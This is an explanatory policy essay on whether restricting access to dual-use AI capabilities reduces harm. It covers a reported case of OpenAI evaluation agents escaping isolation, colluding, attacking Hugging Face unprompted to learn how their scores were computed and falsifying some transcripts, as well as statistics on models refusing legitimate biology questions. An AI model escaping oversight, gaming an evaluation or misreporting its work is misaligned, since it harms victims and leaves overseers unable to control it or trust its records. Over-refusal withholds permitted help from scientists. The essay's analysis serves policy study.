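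Even a perfect replay would show only what the model could have contributed. To find out whether the model was necessary, investigators would have to work out what the attacker would have done without it, including any search for a substitute.

### An attack that nobody ordered

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The agents had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face correctly inferred from this evidence that the intruder was an AI system. It could not determine which model was responsible, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

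Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). They had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability. The victim's evidence had been enough to show that AI was used, but the public learned which models were involved from OpenAI, which had been running them.

Restrictions on other models made the attack harder for its victim, Hugging Face, to investigate. The company first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because it involved malicious software. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

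Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI with unusually good access to the records. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face, and their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores.

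AI was more clearly necessary in this case than in any other discussed here. No human attacker was waiting to use another tool if the agents failed, so the break-in would almost certainly not have happened without them. But probably no single agent was necessary. At least one declined to take part, and the attack went ahead without it. An investigator who calculated PN separately for each of the 700 agents might get a figure near zero every time, as with the two interchangeable models above.

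The agents were also not the only necessary cause. Better isolation or a quicker response from OpenAI might have prevented the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and a monitoring tool had alerted it on 27 June. Restricting public access to the models would have made no difference, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

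Even these records had weaknesses. The agents had made small-scale falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The datasets lacked some relevant activity, and there was so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

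According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations. The investigators would look for the motives behind an agent's behaviour and how training and the conditions of use had produced them. That would require records from both the model's training and the attack, and a victim such as Hugging Face has neither.

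## Whether restricting access reduces harm

A restriction can fail even if the capability it targets has certainly caused harm. Some attackers get past the restriction, others switch to a different tool, and defenders lose the capability too. The net effect is

harm prevented − harm moved to other tools − benefits lost

Suppose attackers using a certain model do $100 million of damage a year, and would do none without AI. The developer then limits the model to customers who pass an identity check. Attackers with stolen accounts still do $20 million of damage with the model, so the check prevents $80 million. The other attackers switch to an open-weight model and do $60 million of damage. Some security teams fail the check or never apply, and miss flaws they would otherwise have fixed, which costs their clients $30 million. The net effect is 80 − 60 − 30 = −10, so the check leaves society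 $10 million a year worse off. In the expected-cost rule described earlier, r is only 0.2 here, because total damage from attacks falls only from $100 million to $80 million.

Modest changes to these figures reverse the result. If the developer approved enough security teams to halve their loss, society would be $5 million better off. If attackers found the open-weight model less useful and did only $40 million of damage with it, the gain would be $10 million. The calculation also omits that attackers who switch to an open-weight model are harder to catch, because they no longer leave transcripts with a developer.

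### Cutting off a drug's ingredients

Few AI restrictions have lasted long enough to study, but governments have restricted the ingredients of illegal drugs, called precursors, for decades. Many precursors also have legal uses. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors by closing a company that was diverting them to drug producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used the sudden shortage as a natural experiment, comparing the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests in California before and after the closure.

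Other drugs provided a check, because the closure should not have affected them directly. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general shift in drug use or in hospital record-keeping is an unlikely explanation for what happened to methamphetamine. The recovery times in the table come from a review of precursor controls by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*

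| Methamphetamine outcome | Change after the closure | Return to about the earlier level |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Price | Tripled | After 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Within 18 months |
| Felony arrests | Fell 50% | Within 18 months |

The closure reduced harm to users' health, but only briefly. It had less effect on other people, since Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. A temporary benefit can still justify a restriction, because the closure prevented at least some hospital admissions in those months rather than just delaying them.

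Most precursor controls did worse. Giommoni and colleagues judged only 14 of 37 effective. Both closures of rogue suppliers worked, as did 5 of the 10 controls on wholesalers, but only 7 of the 25 on shops. The controls that failed targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or left suppliers free to find new sources and routes.

Some controls on drug precursors reduced the number of laboratories police seized but had little effect on drug users. Between 2004 and 2006, many US states restricted sales of medicines containing pseudoephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor. One study in the review found that police seized 36 per cent fewer laboratories afterwards, but that consumption, prices and arrests did not change. Another estimated that a switch to Mexican imports cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have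 caused. A developer's count of the dangerous requests it refused has the same limitation as a count of seized laboratories, because everyone who was refused may have got the same help elsewhere.

Regulators sometimes succeeded by controlling the substitute as well. In 1989 the United States began to control potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use. Cocaine prices rose 36 per cent, but the shortage lasted only one or two years. American production and exports of a direct substitute, sodium permanganate, rose sharply in the early 2000s. After the government began to control sodium permanganate in 2006, cocaine prices doubled and the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32 per cent, with little or no recovery over the following years. Other events may have contributed to these changes. Giommoni and colleagues rated the risk of such confounding as high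 in seven of the 26 studies they reviewed.

Restricting substitutes is harder with AI than with drug ingredients. Drug producers who switch to a new chemical still need a continuing supply, which police can interrupt again, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it and copy it for others.

### Publishing working attacks

People in computer security have long argued about whether to restrict exploit code, a program that shows how to attack a flaw. Researchers who find a flaw often publish such code. Supporters say publishing it pushes companies to fix the flaw faster, while critics say it arms attackers.

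The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) tested both claims with data from nearly 500 organisations on flaws disclosed between 2017 and 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks started an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations also took longer to fix those flaws, averaging 63 days instead of 53. Among flaws that attackers used, those with published code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without.

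These correlations have an obvious confounder. Serious flaws in popular software attract both researchers and attackers, so they would have more exploit code and more attacks even if neither caused the other. The 98-day difference could also partly reflect reverse causation, because an attack already under way may prompt somebody to publish the code. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, on earlier research from the same institute, raises the possibility that security companies notice more of the attacks once code is published, because it helps them write detection signatures.

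Comparing the same flaws before and after publication removes some of these problems. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers had been exploiting secretly. The volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times once the flaws became public. The software's popularity can't explain the increase, since it was much the same before and after. But the study concerns disclosure in general, which spreads news of a flaw as well as instructions for exploiting it.

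Withholding exploit code would not stop most attacks. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that about two-thirds of the exploitation Cyentia's researchers saw inside companies involved no known published code. There is still a fairly good case for waiting to publish until a patch exists, because the delay is short and the data show no sign that early publication speeds up repairs, as it was supposed to. In the net-effect calculation, the benefits lost by waiting are therefore close to zero.

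### Grok's image tool

In January 2026 the AI developer xAI restricted image generation by its chatbot, Grok, after users of the social network X had openly asked it to undress people in photographs. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers but left the separate Grok app open to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced further measures to stop Grok from undressing real people, according to Mahima Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026).

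The European non-profit AI Forensics published one count of the images in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and another in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made more than three million sexualised images in eleven days, according to a document in the records of the US House of Representatives (2026). For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou sampled public conversations with Grok some weeks later.

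| Dates | Counted by | What they counted | Share |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | ---: |
| 25 December–1 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| 29 December–8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images | 65% |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Image conversations that sexualised a real person without consent | 3% |

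Only AI Forensics used the same measure twice, and the share it measured fell by more than 40 percentage points in about two weeks. Its second sample dates from 13 and 14 January, so X's announcement on the 14th can't account for most of the fall. The payment rule, filters that xAI had not announced, and users losing interest amid the outrage could all have contributed, and their effects can't be separated without a control series. The fall in the share could also understate the improvement, because a payment rule should reduce the total number of images.

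Fontana and colleagues' 3 per cent covers a narrower category than the 10 per cent figure, so it does not represent a further fall. After the restriction, Grok still produced such images in about 1,500 of some 50,000 conversations, often in response to requests for small edits such as a more revealing outfit. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. People could also bypass X by using Grok's own website and app, which AI Forensics found produced far more explicit images than X did. On 21 January, Euronews (2026) reported that Grok was still making sexually explicit images despite the new limits. Researchers later told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

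Nobody in these studies followed the users who gave up on Grok, so the amount of substitution is unknown. An earlier restriction provides some evidence. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined a forum on the website 4chan where users ask others to make fake sexual images of people they name or show in photos. After the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images, posts on the forum rose above a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other series used to estimate what would have happened without the law. In a hand-checked sample, 86 per cent of posts were requests for these images. But the rise began only days after 4chan returned from an outage of more than a week, so pent-up demand may explain part of it.

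Abusers who lost access to Grok probably did not all switch to other tools. Websites and apps for undressing people in photographs existed before December 2025, yet abuse on X surged once Grok offered the same thing inside the social network. Fontana and colleagues explain that abusers previously had to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere. Grok combined all four steps in one public reply. People who would type a single sentence to Grok will not necessarily go to that trouble, though determined abusers may. This fits the encouraging signs Hughes and colleagues saw on cybercrime forums that guardrails were limiting new harms.

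### Mythos Preview for selected defenders

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. To keep it from attackers, in April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used difference-in-differences, the method described earlier, to compare 13 large American organisations in the programme with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models.

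Relative to the Chinese firms, those with Mythos Preview increased their disclosures of flaws by about 120 per cent, or 36 per firm each month. Their disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, and they fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before.

The estimate is much smaller and less certain when Mosk compares the same firms with 26 large non-Chinese companies. The first group's disclosures rose by about 40 per cent relative to the second's. This comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic widened the programme, so it misses the later months, when the effect seems to have grown. But the non-Chinese companies could use other leading American models, while the Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to what Mythos Preview itself added.

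More disclosures did not clearly mean fewer attacks. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month, initially 1.4 per cent, fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the non-Chinese companies. The share can fall simply because firms disclose more flaws. If a firm's disclosures rise from 1,000 to 2,200 and attackers exploit 14 flaws in both periods, the share drops from 1.4 to 0.6 per cent. Mosk also found a fall in the share of flaws that attackers were already using when the firms disclosed them, which may mean that defenders were finding more flaws before attackers did. He calls this decline suggestive rather than established.

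Mosk's estimates indicate how the restriction hurt defenders without access. Each excluded firm presumably left flaws in its products that Mythos Preview would have found. Independent researchers had to compete with companies that had the model. Those who had previously worked only on the selected firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, but about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. Some of the benefit therefore reached firms that Anthropic had left out.

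Mosk cannot show whether the restriction prevented attacks, because there is no comparison case in which Anthropic released Mythos Preview to everyone. He measured how access affected selected defenders, so any estimate of the harm attackers would have done with the same access is a guess.

### Filtering Kimi's training data

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses it, so it has to restrict what the model can do. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, tried this by removing material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor.

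The filtering had a measurable effect, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model (9.5 of 57.5 points). An attacker who switched from the older model to the filtered one would still gain a great deal.

General programming ability probably explains much of the hacking ability that remained. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws came from better reasoning about code and greater independence, not from training specifically for that task. If the same is true of Kimi, Moonshot could not remove the hacking ability without making the model a worse programmer. Users may also be able to restore some of the missing 9.5 points with further training. The test did not measure how many attacks the filtering prevented. The most helpful evidence would be a comparison of attackers using the filtered and unfiltered versions, but this is impossible if Moonshot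 published only one of them.

### Legitimate users who are refused

Refusals affect scientists as well as attackers. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) put legitimate biology questions to several models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1 per cent of them and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32 per cent, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none.

Mahato also used 104 pairs of questions, each with one harmless question and one that a model should refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 92 of the harmful questions and 31 of the harmless ones. It told them apart much better than chance, but at these rates it would refuse many legitimate questions when harmful ones are rare. If one question in 1,000 were harmful, the model would refuse more than 300 legitimate questions for every harmful one it refused.

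That figure overstates how much restrictions hinder most biologists, because the harmless questions in these tests resemble dangerous ones. The same model refused none of the tasks in a separate set of ordinary research tasks. Restrictions mainly hinder people whose work looks like misuse, such as virologists.

Adding another filter does not necessarily help. When Mahato tested one on the 104 pairs, it intervened on 11 more harmless questions and on none of the 12 harmful ones that had got through, although he counted its malformed replies as interventions. Another filter caught three more harmful questions without affecting any more harmless ones.

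A scientist whose question is refused may still get an answer by rephrasing it, applying for an exemption, or asking a model that refuses less, as Hugging Face did when hosted models would not analyse the attack on its systems. Attackers can do the same. If only one developer refuses, legitimate users may lose little, but the restriction may also do little to stop attackers. The protection and the loss to legitimate users both grow if all developers refuse. Mahato measured refusals, so his results cannot show whether any of these models' safeguards reduced the risk of a biological attack.

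### How long a restriction can work

If a closed model can do something that no open-weight model can, restricting access to it may reduce harm until an open-weight model catches up. In mid-2026, that took months. Mosk reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

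The simulated attacks on corporate networks suggest a similar lag. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If Kimi K3's one success in July came on a comparable test, an open-weight model first completed such an attack only three or four months later. By then the best closed models were succeeding far more often, so open-weight models were still behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81 per cent on the hacking test, became available to download on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

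Restricting a model can be worthwhile even if an open-weight model catches up within months, but keeping the restriction too long can cancel the gain. Suppose a restriction prevents $6 million of harm a month until an open-weight model catches up after five months, and nothing after that. It costs defenders $2.5 million a month for as long as it lasts. After five months, society is $17.5 million better off. If the restriction stays in place, its continuing cost cancels that gain after another seven months, and from then on it has done more harm than good overall. The developer should lift it once the open-weight model catches up, unless the closed model has since improved and is again well ahead.

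Defenders also have to use the time. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, far longer than a lag of four to seven months. The comparison is rough, since other organisations found some of the flaws and companies can fix a flaw without disclosing it. But if repairs are anywhere near that slow, attackers with an open-weight model will find many of the same flaws before defenders have fixed them.

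Which lag matters also depends on the attack. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in mid-2026, so withholding Mythos Preview could have denied attackers a capability they had no good substitute for. But cheap open models were already good enough for many of the autumn's attacks.

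## The evidence on which developers and governments have acted

xAI restricted Grok's image tool after it already had many victims. Most other restrictions on dual-use capabilities came before anyone had shown that access caused harm. The developers and officials who imposed them relied on test scores, expert opinion and a few incidents. Where that evidence was unclear, the outcome depended on who bore the burden of proof.

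### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, although it had not determined whether the model required them. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards for models with "the ability to significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in acquiring, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

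Opus 4 did clearly better than Anthropic's previous best model on some proxy tasks for weapons work. Some outside testers also reported that it behaved "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold. All of this was evidence of ability. Anthropic did not show that anyone had used a model to cause such harm, and its policy did not require it to.

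The restriction was fairly narrow. Separate AI models, called classifiers, monitored requests and replies and blocked help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the target was help with long projects "additive to what is already possible without large language models", so the baseline was pre-AI. Anthropic was not trying to hide single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests, and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. It also tightened security around the model's weights. Anthropic could remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so a mistaken restriction would have been fairly easy to correct.

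OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for users. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", the company's threshold for "High" capability. It nevertheless chose "to take a precautionary approach" and applied the safeguards its policy requires at that level.

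ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It beat them at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but scored below the median scientist with a doctorate. SecureBio gave it ten difficult biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the system could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They also found that it made mistakes that could set a partly experienced person back by months, and thought beginners would still need practical skills.

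OpenAI's main argument was that earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model past it, which is again the problem of risk creep. A developer that compared ChatGPT agent only with o3 would have found much less reason to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021.

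By contrast, OpenAI judged the same system to be below the High threshold for cybersecurity and did not apply the corresponding safeguards. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a small online shop without being given part of the solution.

*Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for acting on biology without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, and that with this decision it relied on its safeguards for the first time. A virology score cannot show that safeguards work, so OpenAI needed evidence that they would stop someone trying to get past them.

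### Ruling a danger in or out

When evidence does not establish whether a model has reached a danger threshold, the developer's decision depends on what its policy prescribes for unclear cases. Anthropic's policy prescribed stronger safeguards until the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. OpenAI described its caution about ChatGPT agent as a choice.

The 95 per cent interval in the Active Site laboratory trial reached only about 7 percentage points more successes with models, so the trial rules out an effect as large as Righetti's ten-point threshold. If the threshold were five points, the trial could neither establish nor rule out an effect that large. A developer that had to show the danger before strengthening safeguards could then release the model without doing so, but a developer that had to rule the danger out could not.

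The choice of who bears the burden of proof also affects how hard developers try to find out whether a model is dangerous. With a quarter as many participants, the trial's interval would have been about twice as wide, with an upper end of roughly 16 points, and would not have ruled out even a ten-point effect. A small, inconclusive trial like that benefits a developer if regulators must show the danger before restricting the model. If the developer must instead rule out the danger, the model stays restricted after such a trial, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a better trial.

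In terms of the expected-cost rule, suppose that "showing" something means being 90 per cent confident of it. A policy that requires danger to be ruled in restricts a model only when the probability of danger is above 90 per cent. A policy that requires danger to be ruled out restricts the model whenever that probability is above 10 per cent, close to the 8 per cent threshold in the earlier example. Between 10 and 90 per cent, whether the model is restricted depends on where the burden of proof lies.

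Requiring developers to rule out a dangerous capability has a drawback, however, because this becomes harder as models improve. Written biology tests, for example, can no longer rule it out. Precautionary restrictions then become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card applies the same wording about definitive evidence to the reasoning version of that model. Later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card applied the High level in both biology and cybersecurity to a model in the Instant series for the first time. Users who do legitimate work near the threshold face more refusals, even if the model could never have helped a novice build a weapon.

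Developers also judge for themselves whether they have ruled out a danger. Anthropic announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, though it had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic may have followed its revised policy, but outsiders cannot check whether a model falls below ASL-4 without a public definition of that level.

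The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its biological and chemical threshold at the point where a model's help would let people with low to medium resources add expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold covers more than ability, because expected harm also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do. DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below this level so that a model triggers a response before reaching it. This leaves a margin for error in the tests, as Anthropic's wording "sufficiently far below" also does.

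By September 2026, Anthropic was trying to rule out that Mythos 5.1 could replace world-leading weapons expertise, and its conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of the few experts mentioned earlier. When tests cannot rule out a danger, the decision may depend on whom the developer consults.

### American policy from monitoring to licensing

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, reported to President Biden on open-weight models. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting them or to show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks, compare it with thresholds for action, and be ready to restrict access if necessary. Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA asked what risk open weights added beyond that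 from closed models and existing technology. Because the burden of proof was on those who wanted restrictions, the models stayed available.

The same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and revised them in January 2025. In them, NIST asks developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, and manage it before release. The revised draft puts more weight on marginal risk, which developers should assess by comparing what an attacker could do with the model to what they could already do without it. The guidelines are voluntary, so a developer that produced no evidence about these risks could still release its model.

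In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but exempted open-weight models. The rule used the amount of computation as its test and did not require officials to find that a particular model was dangerous. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models.

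In July 2026, British and American government evaluators measured Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights became public. NTIA had recommended this kind of monitoring, but it had also assumed that the government could act on what it learned. Kimi K3's developer was Chinese, so American officials could not prevent the model's publication.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a shift in the American debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking ability. The White House had previously dismissed concerns about AI and national security. In June President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, and the Commerce Department's licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off two models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had still not published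 the framework behind it, so people outside the process could not tell which models it covered or what evidence would lead officials to refuse a release.

### Europe and China

The European Union puts most of the burden of proof on developers. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer may argue that its model is an exception but must substantiate the argument.

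In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it must assess risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They may develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If tests are inconclusive, they should therefore hold the model back or add safeguards. As at Anthropic, though, the developer decides what is acceptable and whether the model meets that standard.

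Article 93 of the Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Neither standard requires anyone to have suffered harm. The article requires a substantiated concern only for the first request, so it is less clear what evidence a recall would need.

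Under China's proposed export controls, officials would have to decide only whether an AI technology was on a list, without making a finding about each model. Exporters of listed technologies would need a licence. The commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 technologies on 16 October 2026 and gave preventing misuse as one of its aims. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

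The draft could affect attackers elsewhere, because Chinese open-weight models are the main substitutes for restricted American ones. But it exempts technology that is already public and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. How much the rules would limit Kimi K3's successors therefore depends on how readily the ministry grants licences.

### What American regulators would have to find

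State laws already require developers to produce some evidence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, which would have counted some events as "critical safety incidents" even if nobody was hurt. State definitions more often require actual harm, so they are more likely to exclude near misses that could warn officials of a rare disaster.

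Three AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in what the regulator would have to find before the government could block a model.

The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets out the finding in the most detail. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that the model "materially contributes", in a single incident, to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with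 a weapon that was "not otherwise publicly available", a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

The Secretary could act before a disaster happened, and would have to show only that the model could contribute to one, which is easier to prove than that the model is necessary for one. But the words "not otherwise publicly available" still require some comparison with what people could get without the model. If an open-weight model already gives the same help, a developer could argue that its own model adds nothing the bill covers. The bill would prevent risk creep only if officials and courts did not count a downloadable model's answers as publicly available.

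The phrase "single incident" could also exclude damage spread across many attacks. If cheap AI agents caused 2,000 break-ins that each did $1 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no break-in would come near the threshold. The emergency power would not apply unless officials could treat all the break-ins as one incident. The attacks in autumn 2026 were closer to this pattern than to a single catastrophe.

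The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require the full written finding and last 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill allows a shorter restriction on weaker evidence, which is sensible when officials expect to learn more, and access returns by default if they do not learn more.

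Outside an emergency, under the July version, government-licensed private assessors would examine whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test is close to the expected-cost rule and has the same difficulty with uncertain probabilities. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

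Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse the burden of proof by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Schiff had argued for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), partly because developers were starting to "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents". The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence of that danger, but weaker evidence for requiring approval before public release, because it happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

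The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, uses different standards for emergencies and ordinary releases. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For ordinary releases, Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models against federal standards, and the Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

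SAFE would also apply before a company used a model internally, so it fits the Hugging Face case better. The regulator could limit how quickly a developer's models gained new capabilities and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The emergency power would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. Open-weight models were recently four to seven months behind the best American ones on cyber tasks, so an equivalent of a model that evaluators would have blocked might be freely available before the evaluators started work.

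### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Some developers have asked for rules of this kind. In October 2026 Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would confine government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Critics said the draft would let companies dictate acceptable body counts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* gives the threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as in the FRONTIER Act. Officials could act on a risk of that size without waiting for 50 people to die, but the critics are right that the government could not act on smaller dangers.

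Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to look for evidence, and would not require a finding that the model was dangerous.

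David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the companies they are supposed to control, for example by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. Anthropic could benefit from rules it helped write, and established companies can pay for evaluators more easily than new ones.

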